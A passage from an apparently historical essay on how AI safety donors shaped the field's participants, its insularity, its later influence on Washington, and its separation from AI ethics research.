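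Donors' influence on who could take part seems stronger. *Field-building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* identifies career advice, web forums, forecasting, research papers and prize competitions as the ways the community developed and spread its ideas. Web forums needed little money, but paid advisers and prizes needed donors, and none of these depended on a university department. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* argues that researchers worried about existential risk escaped academia's baggage by building their own intellectual world, but perhaps lost some of academia's strengths. Without the four donors, more of the work in 2017 would have gone through philosophy and computer science departments. It would have been slower and less daring, and more of its critics could have refereed it.

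Later writers complain of the same narrowness. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) argues that researchers should publish their materials and let outsiders check their claims, partly because the community relies so much on trust and reputation. *Signals in the Noise* (2026), which proposes an institution to watch for AI escaping control, warns that safety philanthropists' particular assumptions about the danger and its timing could influence what the institution looks for. It still recommends philanthropic funding, because companies would have a worse conflict of interest.

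The effect on politics came mostly after 2017. *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of congressional and federal agency fellows whose salaries Open Philanthropy funded, described them as "potentially boxing out other worries". The evidence that money for AI risk crowded out other concerns in earlier years is weak. Research on bias grew while Musk and Open Philanthropy were giving, and by 2017 it had large donors of its own. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* describes a more lasting result: safety and ethics researchers use many of the same words but work largely apart. Separate donors did not cause all of that separation, but they allowed each group to grow without needing the other.
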